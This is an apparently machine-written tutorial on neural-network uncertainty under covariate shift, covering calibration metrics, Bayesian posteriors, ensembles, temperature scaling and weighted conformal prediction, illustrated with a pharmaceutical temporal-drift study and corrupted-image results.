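# Neural network uncertainty when inputs shift: fixed priors and priors that depend on the new input

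## Covariate shift, predictive uncertainty and Bayesian neural networks

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights on examples so that the function predicts an outcome y from measured features x. Many networks also give an uncertainty estimate with each prediction, either as a probability for every possible answer or as a range around a predicted number. Users can act on these estimates only if the more uncertain predictions are wrong more often. This tends to hold when new data resemble the training data and to fail when they differ.

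*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model that tests people by the sound of their cough. The model is trained on one collection of recordings and then released as a phone application. Users cough into their own phones, whose microphones change the sound. The relationship between coughs and health stays the same, but the recordings no longer resemble those used in training. The model should be less certain of its answers on these recordings, but ordinary training does not guarantee that it will be.

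### How inputs shift

Statisticians call the measured features covariates. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs between training and use, while the relation of outcome to input stays the same: $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ does not. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, write the two situations as

$$p_{\text{train}}(x,y) = p_{\text{train}}(x)\,p(y \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{test}}(x,y) = p_{\text{test}}(x)\,p(y \mid x).$$

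The second factor is the same in both. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the rule that assigns labels to pictures has not changed. A network that had learned this rule for every possible picture would lose no accuracy on the cartoons. Real networks learn the rule only for pictures like those in their training data, and their output on other pictures depends on the architecture and on chance details of training.

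Selection bias is covariate shift that arises because some kinds of cases were more likely than others to enter the training data. As *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) explains, this typically happens when cases with certain features are costly or difficult to collect. In an example from *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021), a model predicts cholesterol from blood pressure, and its training data come from patients who complained of chest pain. Their blood pressures need not be distributed like those of the general population. Whether this is covariate shift and nothing more depends on a further fact: among people with the same blood pressure, those with and without chest pain must have the same spread of cholesterol levels. If the people in pain have higher cholesterol even then, the training data also misrepresent $p(y \mid x)$. The paper splits the total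 shift accordingly,

$$I(xy;t) = I(x;t) + I(y;t \mid x),$$

where t marks whether selection put a case in the training or the test data, and I, the mutual information, measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term on the right is the covariate shift. The second is the change in the relation between input and outcome, which the literature calls concept shift or concept drift.

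Temporal drift is a change in the data distribution over time, between training and use. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that makes predictions about customers from socio-economic factors, while the make-up of its customer base changes over the years. If customers with the same socio-economic factors still behave as they did before, the drift is pure covariate shift. Often their behaviour changes too, and the drift is only partly covariate shift.

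A change in $p(y \mid x)$ is a different problem and a harder one for the methods in the sections below. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, notes that a cough with cold-like symptoms causes little concern today but suggested a coronavirus infection during the pandemic. If the symptoms are identical in both periods, finding out that the old predictions are wrong requires new labels, because the inputs look the same. The term "covariate shift" is also used more loosely than the equations suggest. Valdenegro-Toro applies it to inputs from new classes, although a classifier with no label for foxes cannot classify a fox correctly.

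### Noise in the outcome and uncertainty about the model

Predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome. For example, repeated measurements of a table with a ruler will differ, however many one takes. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model, which more data can reduce. In Valdenegro-Toro's example, a network trained on a hundred dogs and one cat fails on many cats, and training it on more pictures of cats would fix this.

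For a numerical outcome the two parts add up. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the identity, with θ for the weights, D for the training data and x* for a new input whose outcome y* is unknown:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid D}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y^* \mid x^*, \theta)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_{\theta \mid D}\big(\mathbb{E}[y^* \mid x^*, \theta]\big).$$

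The first term is the average noise variance. The second is the disagreement between the predictions from different settings of the weights that remain plausible after training. Suppose three equally plausible settings predict a child's height as 110, 112 and 114 centimetres, each with a noise variance of 16. The disagreement adds about 2.7, so the total variance is 18.7 and the standard deviation is 4.3 centimetres. For a child unlike those in the training data, the three predictions might be 100, 112 and 124. The noise term is still 16, but the disagreement is now 96, and the standard deviation rises to 10.6 centimetres.

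A classifier's uncertainty can be split in a similar way. Suppose two plausible networks estimate the probability that a picture shows a cat. If both give 50%, all of the uncertainty is noise. If one gives 0% and the other 100%, all of it is disagreement between the networks. The average is 50% in both cases, so a user who sees only the average cannot tell them apart.

Covariate shift should mainly affect the disagreement term. The noise term can also become unreliable, because a network that estimates noise learns to do so from the same training data, and Valdenegro-Toro warns that such estimates are not valid outside that data.

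The division between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the algebra suggests. Haußmann and colleagues note that a die roll is noise to a coarse model but predictable to one that tracks the die's motion in enough detail. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) observe that the field has no universally accepted definition of the two kinds. They object to the usual definition because disagreement between plausible models can be small even when all of them are wrong, for instance when the whole family of models is too simple for the data. To test this, they built 13 partly synthetic datasets in which they could compute the correct uncertainty, and ran 17 methods on them. Most methods tracked the spread of plausible functions better than they tracked the expected error of the prediction, because they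 missed the predictor's bias.

### Measuring uncertainty

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the class given the highest probability is correct, so a correct answer at 51% counts the same as one at 99%. The root mean squared error (RMSE), the usual score for numerical predictions, compares the predicted mean with the outcome and does not depend on the stated range. Neither score measures uncertainty, so a method can improve on both while its uncertainty estimates get worse.

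A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. To compute the expected calibration error, we group predictions into bins by confidence, take the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the predictions. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If 48 of the first group (80%) and 26 of the second (65%) are correct, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

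A classifier can have a low calibration error even if its confidence is uninformative. If it is right 80% of the time and attaches 80% confidence to every answer, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Haußmann and colleagues add that the result depends on the choice of bins and can hide failures. Pooling familiar and shifted inputs is one way to hide them. Suppose 60 predictions each carry 80% confidence and 48 are correct, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. The 48 might include all 30 familiar cases but only 18 of the 30 shifted ones, which would make the classifier badly overconfident on the shifted inputs.

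The negative log-likelihood is harder to game. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. It is 0.11 if that probability was 90%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 4.61 if it was 1%. Suppose two classifiers each answer nine out of ten yes-or-no questions correctly, one with 99% confidence in every answer and the other with 90%. The first averages 0.47 and the second 0.33. Nearly all of the first classifier's score comes from its one confident mistake.

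For a numerical prediction with a Gaussian range of mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score is, apart from constants,

$$\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

For a Gaussian prediction with standard deviation σ, the negative log-likelihood is, up to scale and an additive constant, log σ² plus the squared error divided by σ². If the prediction misses by 3 units, this is 9.0 when σ is 1, 3.2 when σ is 3, and 4.7 when σ is 10. It is lowest when σ equals the size of the error, and it penalizes a range that is too narrow more heavily than one that is too wide. The squared error is 9 in all three cases. Statisticians call the negative log-likelihood a proper scoring rule because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution. The score depends on both the prediction and its uncertainty, so a better score alone does not show which of the two improved.

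The last measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), shows how well uncertainty scores separate shifted inputs from familiar ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen shifted input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. If familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and shifted inputs score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the shifted input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

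The AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. Dividing all six scores by a hundred leaves it at 0.89, so a network can have a high AUROC even if its stated probabilities are very inaccurate. The AUROC is also lower when a network is confident about a shifted input that it classifies correctly. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on pictures of clothing, where none of its answers could be right. The AUROC was 0.97, yet the network still gave some of the pictures very low uncertainty. Wizgall and colleagues argue that success at detecting unfamiliar inputs does not establish that the estimate of model uncertainty is correct, and that a perfect estimate need not succeed at detection.

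### Bayes' rule for the weights

The disagreement term needs a collection of plausible weights, and Bayesian statistics supplies a rule for finding them. One starts with a prior $p(\theta)$, a probability distribution over the weights before the training labels are taken into account. A common choice is an independent Gaussian centred on zero for each weight. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior by the probability that each setting of the weights gives to the training labels:

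$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(\theta)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)}{\int p(\theta')\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta')\,d\theta'}.$$

The result is the posterior. A Bayesian neural network makes its prediction at x* by averaging over this distribution instead of relying on one setting of the weights:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta.$$

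This is the posterior predictive distribution. In practice, one draws several weight settings from the posterior, runs the network on x* with each, and averages the outputs.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, with y = θx plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the prior on θ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The training data are 24 cases, each with x equal to 1 or −1. The posterior is then Gaussian with variance 1/(1 + 24) = 0.04, whatever the labels are. If the labels give a posterior mean of 2, the prediction at a new input x* has mean 2x* and variance 0.04(x*)² + 1, where the first term is the disagreement among plausible values of θ and the second is the noise.

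Real networks may have millions of weights, which makes the integral in the denominator of Bayes' rule infeasible to compute. Sampling methods can get close to the true posterior, but they require a great deal of computation. Izmailov and colleagues needed several hours on eight specialized processors even for small networks. Most practitioners use methods that require less computation.

### Cheaper substitutes

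The maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution is the single setting of weights with the highest posterior density, found by maximizing $\log p(D \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta)$. With a Gaussian prior, $\log p(\theta)$ penalizes the squared size of the weights, so this is close to ordinary regularized training. In the one-weight model, the MAP solution is θ = 2. It predicts 20 at x* = 10, as the full posterior does, but with a variance of 1 instead of 5. The second term of the variance, which measures how much predictions differ across settings of the weights, is zero because MAP uses only one setting.

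A deep ensemble restores some disagreement by training several networks on the same data with the same architecture but different random starting weights, then averaging their predictions. Five networks is typical; Izmailov and colleagues used ten. Because the training objective has many good solutions, different starts end in different places, and the spread of the predictions is used as the measure of model uncertainty. The method is simple and hard to beat in practice, but the spread depends on how many distinct solutions training reaches. The one-weight model has only one solution, so every network in the ensemble would arrive at θ = 2 and make identical predictions, even at x* = 10.

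Variational inference approximates the posterior by the closest member of a simple family. Usually the family gives every weight its own Gaussian with an adjustable mean and variance, which doubles the number of quantities to learn. Call such a distribution q. "Closest" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, which is zero when two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. One cannot compute the divergence from q to the posterior directly, because the posterior contains the intractable integral $p(D)$. But the following identity holds for every q:

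$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)}_{\text{ELBO}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid D)\big).$$

The left side does not depend on q, so raising the first part on the right must lower the last one. That first part is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which has no intractable terms. Its first term is high when weights drawn from q fit the training labels, and its second subtracts a penalty for moving q away from the prior. Training repeatedly draws weights from the current q, runs the network on the training data, computes the two terms, and adjusts q's means and variances slightly to raise the ELBO.

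Haußmann and colleagues point out that the true posterior lies outside the simple family in all relevant cases, so the approximation always has some error. This error can grow with distance from the data. Suppose an approximation in the one-weight model had the right mean but a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.04. At x* = 1, the predictive variance would be 1.01 instead of 1.04, a difference too small for tests on familiar data to catch. At x* = 10, it would be 2 instead of 5.

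### What a new input changes

In the posterior predictive integral, the test input x* appears only in the likelihood $p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta)$, not in the posterior $p(\theta \mid D)$. By Bayes' rule, learning x* without its outcome would multiply the posterior by $p(x^* \mid \theta, D)$. A standard network makes no assumption linking its weights to how inputs arise, so this factor is the same for all θ and cancels.

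Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, start from this point. They write that a new test input leaves the posterior unchanged, which is correct, and that it therefore does not affect predictive uncertainty, which goes too far. In the one-weight model, the posterior variance is 0.04 for every x*, but the predictive variance is 1.04 at x* = 1 and 5 at x* = 10, because the same range of plausible slopes produces a wider range of predictions farther from zero. Predictive uncertainty can therefore grow with distance even under a fixed prior, meaning one that does not depend on the test input.

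Predictive uncertainty can also grow very little away from the training data. If we replace x in the model with tanh(x), a function common inside neural networks that levels off just below 1 for large inputs, and keep the same prior and the same 24 training inputs, the predictive variance is again 1.04 at x* = 1 but only 1.07 at x* = 10. The data don't favour either version, because all the training inputs are at 1 and −1, where both can fit equally well. How fast the uncertainty grows away from the data therefore depends on the architecture and the prior.

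According to Haußmann and colleagues, whether uncertainty rises under a shift depends on the method, and most methods are calibrated only for new data from the same distribution as the old. A fixed prior can also fail in the opposite way. Izmailov and colleagues found with corrupted images that it can scatter predictions at random when a feature that never varied in training begins to vary. To address this, Slavutsky and Blei make the prior depend on the new input, replacing $p(\theta)$ with $p(\theta \mid x_{1:n}, x^*)$, so that the distribution over the weights is different for each prediction.

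## Drug-discovery assays: uncertainty estimates under drift over time

Pharmaceutical companies train models to predict the result of a laboratory test, or assay, from a molecule's structure. Chemists use the predictions to choose which molecules to make and measure next, so the model is always applied to molecules newer than its training data, often from chemical families the company had not tried before. In *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data*, Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable uncertainty estimates remain in this setting. They used a company's internal records, which give the date of every measurement. Public databases usually give only a publication date, which may be much later than the experiment.

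### Fifteen assays in five periods

The records cover 15 assays. Seven are target-based, meaning that each measures whether compounds act on a protein that one project is trying to influence. These have between 5,082 and 14,605 compounds each. The other eight measure general properties that matter for almost any drug, such as solubility, breakdown by the liver, or interference with a potassium channel in the heart. Chemists run these across many projects, and the largest has 92,161 compounds.

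The researchers turned every measurement into a yes-or-no label for whether the compound is in the preferred class. In most target-based assays, a compound is in this class if a concentration below one micromolar blocks half of the protein's activity. The input x is a fingerprint, a list of 4,096 zeros and ones that records which small fragments the molecule contains.

They then divided each assay's history into five periods with roughly equal numbers of compounds. In the first setting, they trained a model on period 1, tuned it on period 2, and tested it on period 3. In the second, they trained on periods 1 and 2 and tested on period 4. In the third, they trained on periods 1 to 3 and tested on period 5. A full period always separated training from testing, as it might in a real project.

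The researchers measured drift in the fingerprints with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the average similarity within the old set of molecules, plus the average within the new set, minus twice the average between the sets. The similarity of two molecules is the number of fragments they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If the average similarity is 0.30 within each set and 0.25 between the sets, the discrepancy is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.50 = 0.10. It is close to zero if the two sets have the same distribution. Between the tuning and test periods, the discrepancy ranged from 0.017 to 0.130 in the target-based assays and from 0.004 to 0.029 in the general ones.

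The labels drifted as well. In the target-based assay TB-7, the share of compounds in the preferred class was 30% in the first period, then 72%, 47%, 19% and 8%. In TB-3, the share rose from 78% to 96%. In the solubility assay, it stayed between 43% and 53%. Friesacher and colleagues attribute the difference to the way a team looks for a compound that acts on one protein, trying one chemical series after another, some much more successful than others.

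### Which part is covariate shift

The share of preferred compounds can change under pure covariate shift. Suppose 80% of the compounds with a certain ring are active, and 10% of those without it. If the share of compounds with the ring falls from 50% to 10%, the overall share of active compounds falls from 45% to 17%, even though the relation between structure and activity, $p(y \mid x)$, has not changed.

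But the same fall could come from label shift, in which $p(y)$ changes while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Suppose 60% of active compounds have the ring and 20% of inactive ones do. When half of all compounds are active, Bayes' rule gives a compound with the ring a 75% chance of being active. When only 8% are active, the chance is 21%. A network trained in the earlier period would be badly overconfident about these compounds even though their fingerprints resemble those in its training data.

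Friesacher and colleagues measured $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ but did not test whether $p(y \mid x)$ changed, so their data do not distinguish between the two explanations. There is a physical reason to expect mostly covariate shift, since the same molecule should give the same result in the same assay in any year. But a fingerprint lists a molecule's fragments and omits much of its structure. If the omitted features drift over time, compounds with the same fingerprint can behave differently in later periods. A change in laboratory procedure would have the same effect.

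*Validation Strategy Dominates Model Choice in Chronological QSAR Evaluation* compares ways of testing models that predict a compound's activity from its structure (QSAR stands for quantitative structure–activity relationship). With the training compounds held fixed, performance dropped substantially when the test set contained only structurally novel compounds, and much more when the test compounds came from later years. Requiring the later compounds to be structurally novel as well lowered it only slightly further. So unfamiliar structure, at least as the novelty filter defines it, accounts for only part of the loss over time. The rest could come from a change in $p(y \mid x)$, or from a change in the inputs that the filter did not detect.

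### Ensembles and Bayesian networks on later compounds

Friesacher and colleagues compared five models. The two baselines were a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and a plain neural network. A deep ensemble averaged the predictions of 25 such networks. Monte Carlo dropout ran a single network 400 times, each time with random units switched off, and averaged the results. The last model was a Bayesian neural network trained by variational inference, with a fixed Gaussian prior whose variance the researchers did not tune.

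They measured calibration with a variant of the expected calibration error that puts equal numbers of predictions in each of ten bins. They also reported the negative log-likelihood and the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen compound from the preferred class gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen compound outside it.

The methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs improved calibration on the general assays, where drift was small. Of the 24 combinations of assay and setting, the ensemble was among the best-calibrated models in 13, the Bayesian network in 11, and the plain network in 5. Most of this advantage disappeared on the target-based assays, where drift was larger. Of 21 combinations, the ensemble was among the best-calibrated in 13 and the plain network in 11, and each was among the best on negative log-likelihood in 13.

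The ensemble also ranked compounds only slightly better than the plain network. In the last period its AUROC on TB-1 was 0.614, compared with 0.586 for the plain network, and the gap was smaller on every other assay. The Bayesian network's results varied widely between assays. It ranked compounds best on the metabolic stability assay (0.745), but it scored 0.289 on TB-2, so it usually put compounds in the wrong order there. The plain network scored 0.793 on that assay. Drift alone is unlikely to explain the Bayesian network's poor results, because it also scored 0.511, barely above chance, on solubility, a large assay with little drift. The variational approximation or the untuned prior may be the cause.

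Changes in negative log-likelihood over time are hard to interpret because a period in which nearly all compounds have the same label is easy to predict. The table compares the plain network with a constant forecast that uses the true share of preferred compounds in the test period as every compound's probability of being preferred. This forecast has an unfair advantage because nobody knows that share beforehand, but it uses no information about individual molecules.

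| Assay | Preferred share in test periods 3, 4, 5 | Plain network | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| TB-1 | 42%, 24%, 36% | 0.69, 0.44, 0.73 | 0.68, 0.55, 0.65 |
| TB-3 | 79%, 88%, 96% | 0.49, 0.45, 0.19 | 0.51, 0.37, 0.18 |
| TB-7 | 47%, 19%, 8% | 0.78, 0.48, 0.35 | 0.69, 0.49, 0.28 |
| Solubility | 49%, 53%, 43% | 0.60, 0.61, 0.59 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.68 |
| Lipophilicity | 61%, 55%, 53% | 0.59, 0.64, 0.53 | 0.67, 0.69, 0.69 |

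On TB-7 the network's score improves from 0.78 to 0.35, but the constant forecast's score improves by about as much, from 0.69 to 0.28. In the last period the network scores worse than the constant forecast on all three target-based assays in the table, although it ranks compounds better than chance on each of them. On TB-1 its score of 0.73 is even worse than the 0.69 from answering 50% every time. On solubility and lipophilicity it beats the constant forecast in every period. The network's probabilities in the target-based assays are therefore unreliable even where its ranking is useful.

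Friesacher and colleagues suggest that the ensembles and Bayesian networks failed more because of the change in labels than the change in fingerprints. They reason that these methods account for uncertainty about the model and so should become less confident on unfamiliar molecules. But they may not, because the members of an ensemble can agree completely on an input far from the training data, as the one-weight model showed. The study reports how good the averaged probabilities were, but not whether disagreement rose on novel compounds, so we can't tell from it which step failed.

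The study also does not compare its results with a random split of the same assays, so we do not know how well calibrated the models would have been without drift. In addition, the target-based assays are smaller on average, which makes overfitting more likely. Size is probably not the whole explanation, since three of the general assays have only 12,875 to 14,062 compounds, and the ensemble or the Bayesian network still did best on two of them.

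A method that did well in one period often did not in the next. Only two of the seven target-based assays and two of the eight general ones had a method that stayed among the best-calibrated in all three settings. The researchers conclude that a company should re-evaluate its models whenever it adds new data.

### Recalibration and temperature scaling

The usual way to fix a network's poor calibration is to adjust its probabilities after training, using labelled cases it did not train on. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of this recalibration with other methods under shift. Recalibration worked well on data like the training data, but ensembles and other methods that build uncertainty into training overtook it as the shift grew. Later studies confirm the first part of that result, but in the pharmaceutical data, ensembles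 were seldom better than a plain network under the largest drift.

Friesacher and colleagues tested two recalibration methods, both fitted on data from the period just before the test period. Platt scaling passes the network's scores through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, while Venn–ABERS prediction fits a more flexible rising curve. In the third setting, at least one method improved the ensemble's calibration on four of the seven target-based assays and four of the eight general ones. The benefit shrank as the fingerprints of the tuning and test periods became less similar.

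On TB-1, recalibration with Platt scaling lowered the random forest's calibration error from 0.26 to 0.16 in the first setting but raised it from 0.14 to 0.21 in the third. Changes in the class shares may explain the difference. In the first setting, the preferred share fell from 68% in training to 53% in the tuning period and 42% in the test period, so a correction that lowered the probabilities moved them in the right direction. In the third setting, the share averaged 54% in training, dropped to 24% in the tuning period, and rose to 36% in the test period. A correction fitted to the tuning period would therefore lower the probabilities too much for the test period.

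Temperature scaling is the simplest form of recalibration and has become standard for neural networks. A classifier produces one number $z_k$, called a logit, for each class k. Temperature scaling divides all of them by the same positive number T and then converts them to probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If T is above 1, the probabilities move closer together, and if it is below 1, they move further apart. The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The chosen T is the value that gives the trained network the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled cases held back from training.

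Suppose a two-class network often produces logits of 2 and 0, which correspond to 88% confidence, but is right in only 73% of these cases. Setting T = 2 turns the logits into 1 and 0, which lowers the confidence to 73%. Now suppose shifted inputs also produce logits of 2 and 0, but the network is right on only 55% of them. The correct temperature for these inputs would be about 10, but it would also lower confidence on the familiar inputs to 55%, even though the network is right on 73% of them. No single T is right for both groups, because it gives identical logits the same confidence. If accuracy on the shifted inputs fell below 50%, no temperature would be high enough, because the favoured class always keeps at least half of the probability.

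T is also fixed before the new input x* arrives, so x* can affect the result only through its logits. If the network produces large logits for unfamiliar inputs, its predictions keep most of their confidence after temperature scaling.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on satellite and aerial images in *Beyond Accuracy*. They took 16 networks that turn an image into a list of features, eight pretrained on images of the Earth and most of the others on ordinary photographs. They kept these networks unchanged and trained a linear layer on top of each to classify scenes. Then they fitted T on 400 clean images per dataset and added artificial cloud at five levels of severity. Cloud over a known scene is covariate shift as long as enough ground is visible to determine the label.

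At the third grade, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. The average expected calibration error changed little with temperature scaling, going from 0.400 to 0.403 for the networks pretrained on images of the Earth and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on photographs. Some individual networks changed more. The error of Prithvi, one of the Earth-observation networks, fell by 0.066, while that of Swin-Tiny, which had been the best-calibrated network under cloud at 0.09, rose by 0.069. These changes would be expected if T, which was learned on clean images and then applied under cloud, was above 1 for Prithvi and below 1 for Swin-Tiny.

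Averaging five separately trained linear layers helped only partly. The layers shared the same unchanged network, and a linear classifier has essentially one best solution, so their predictions could not differ much. Under severe cloud, confidence also stopped being useful for deciding which images to pass to a person. Setting aside the least confident 10% of images raised accuracy on the rest when the images were clean, but barely raised it under severe cloud.

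Lehmann and colleagues had more success when they replaced the linear layer with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that assigns probabilities to whole functions instead of choosing one. This roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud at similar accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. A model that was less confident about everything could produce the same pattern, so the result does not establish that the Gaussian process's uncertainty responded to the cloud. The Gaussian process was also harder to fit, and their first version gave unstable results for several networks.

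Recalibration can follow a drift if new labels keep arriving. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, study a policy that refits the correction every year on the previous year's outcomes, using 1.35 million loans. Even then, the correction is a year old when the lender applies it, and it makes the same adjustment for any two borrowers with the same score. Drug-discovery teams also most need predictions for molecules that nobody has measured.

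### Conformal prediction and the density ratio

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, either a range for a numerical outcome or a list of labels for a class. It guarantees how often the set contains the true outcome, even if the underlying model is poor. The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning equally probable in any order. This holds for independent draws from one distribution, but usually not for compounds from successive years.

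Suppose a model predicts a numerical property, and its errors on three calibration compounds are 1, 2 and 6. We want ranges that contain the true value at least half the time. Under exchangeability, the error on a new compound is equally likely to have any of the four ranks by size. It therefore has a probability of one half of being at most 2, so the range is the prediction plus or minus 2.

Drift over time breaks conformal prediction's guarantee that its prediction sets contain the true label at a chosen rate. *Studying and mitigating the effects of data drifts on ML model performance* reports conformal predictions for 12 toxicity-related endpoints from ChEMBL, a public database, split by publication date. The target rate was 80%. The sets contained the true label 81% of the time in cross-validation on the training data, but only 56% of the time on the newest compounds, averaged over the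 classes and endpoints.

The standard reply is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new data. Tibshirani and colleagues proposed this in 2019, using as the weight the ratio of the two input densities,

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}.$$

With calibration errors $s_i$ and a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the half-width of the range is the smallest q for which

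$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i \le q} w(x_i)}{\sum_{j} w(x_j) + w(x^*)} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The new input's weight appears in the denominator but not the numerator, because the input's error is unknown and the method treats it as infinite.

In the example, suppose chemists move towards compounds like C, and the new compound is one of these. The ratio is now 0.5 for compounds like A and B and 2 for compounds like C. The calibration compounds therefore have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 2, and the new compound has a weight of 2, for a total of 5. Dividing each weight by 5 and adding up from the smallest error gives 0.1 at an error of 1, 0.2 at 2, and 0.6 at 6. The sum first reaches one half at 6, so the range widens from ±2 to ±6.

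This method does respond to the new input. If the new compound were of a kind eight times as common now as in training, its weight would be 8 out of a total of 11. The three calibration compounds would together contribute only 3/11, or 27%. Because this is less than one half, the method would return an infinite range. That range is of little use to a chemist, but it reflects how little can be learned from the old data.

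All of this depends on knowing w. Suppose each calibration compound represents a third of the training population, and every compound in that third has the same error. In the new population, the shares are one sixth, one sixth and two thirds. If we miss the shift and set every ratio to 1, the range goes back to ±2 and contains the true value for one compound in three instead of the guaranteed one in two.

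Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, deal with the case in which the ratio is itself an estimate. They also address a second weakness. The usual guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn, so any particular set can give ranges that are too narrow. Their method represents this uncertainty by multiplying each weight by a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and then rescaling:

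$$\tilde V_i = \frac{w_i E_i}{\sum_j w_j E_j}.$$

Ignoring the new compound's own weight, random numbers of 2, 1 and 0.5 would give A, B and C shares of 40%, 20% and 40%, while 0.5, 0.5 and 1 would give them 10%, 10% and 80%. Each draw represents one plausible version of the new population. A range of ±2 has a predicted miss rate of 40% in the first draw and 80% in the second. The method picks the narrowest range that keeps the miss rate below the target in a chosen fraction of the draws, such as 90%, but never one narrower than the ordinary weighted range.

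They also prove a bound on the harm from a wrong ratio. Apart from terms for sampling error and for a change in $p(y \mid x)$, the true miss rate can exceed its target by at most the average error in w times half the amount by which the miss rate varies between kinds of input. In the example, setting every ratio to 1 gives an average error of 2/3, and at ±2 the miss rate varies from 0 for compounds like A and B to 1 for compounds like C. The product is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, which equals the difference between the actual miss rate, 2/3, and the 1/3 predicted using the wrong ratios. If the ranges were wide enough for C and narrow enough for A that all compounds had the same miss rate, a wrong ratio would do no harm.

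In Lou and Luo's experiments on synthetic and real covariate shifts, their method failed at about the intended rate, while methods that ignored the shift failed too often. More calibration data made the unweighted Bayesian version worse, because the data reduced its uncertainty about the wrong population.

However, a user can't fully check the estimated ratio. One partial check is the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, which is the number of equally weighted cases that the weighted ones are equivalent to. For weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 2, it is 9/4.5 = 2, so the three compounds count as two. A very low value suggests that few calibration cases resemble the new data. A high value doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, because an estimate that missed the shift can also produce one. For example, if every ratio is set to 1, the three compounds count as three even when the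 data have shifted.

This approach is difficult to apply to drug discovery. Estimating a ratio of densities over 4,096 fragments is hard. In assays such as TB-7, similar compounds also tend to come from the same period, so a new chemical series may have almost no counterpart among the old compounds. The true ratio is then very large, but Lou and Luo's bound requires the estimated ratio to stay below some limit. The weights also correct only for covariate shift. If $p(y \mid x)$ has changed too, the ranges can be wrong even with a perfect ratio.

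## Corrupted images: how a fixed prior fails on features that never varied

The Bayesian network in the drug-discovery study used variational inference, so its poor results may come from a bad approximation to the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues largely removed this problem in 2021 by sampling the posteriors of small image classifiers very accurately, using a great deal of computation. Their Bayesian networks were about as accurate as ordinarily trained networks, or better, on clean images, but much less accurate on many corrupted ones. This happens because the training data leave some weights undetermined, which a model with two weights can illustrate.

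### A feature that is always zero

Suppose y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ plus noise of variance 1, and both weights have the prior N(0, 1). The 24 training cases have x₁ equal to 1 or −1, as in the one-weight model, but x₂ is always 0. The term θ₂x₂ is then always 0, so all values of θ₂ fit the training labels equally well, and the posterior for θ₂ is the same as its prior, N(0, 1).

Now suppose a new input has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. The term 3θ₂ has mean 0 and variance 9, so the predictive variance rises from 1.04 to 10.04. This seems reasonable for a model with no evidence about x₂. But if the prior on θ₂ has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the variance rises by only 0.09, to 1.13. If the true value of θ₂ is 2, the prediction misses by about 6, which is 1.9 standard deviations under the wide prior and 5.6 under the narrow one.

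The training data can't show which prior is better, because both give the same predictions for every training case. Cross-validation doesn't help either, since held-out cases from the same source also have x₂ = 0. So a fixed prior can raise uncertainty on an unfamiliar input, but we can't use this data to check the size of the increase.

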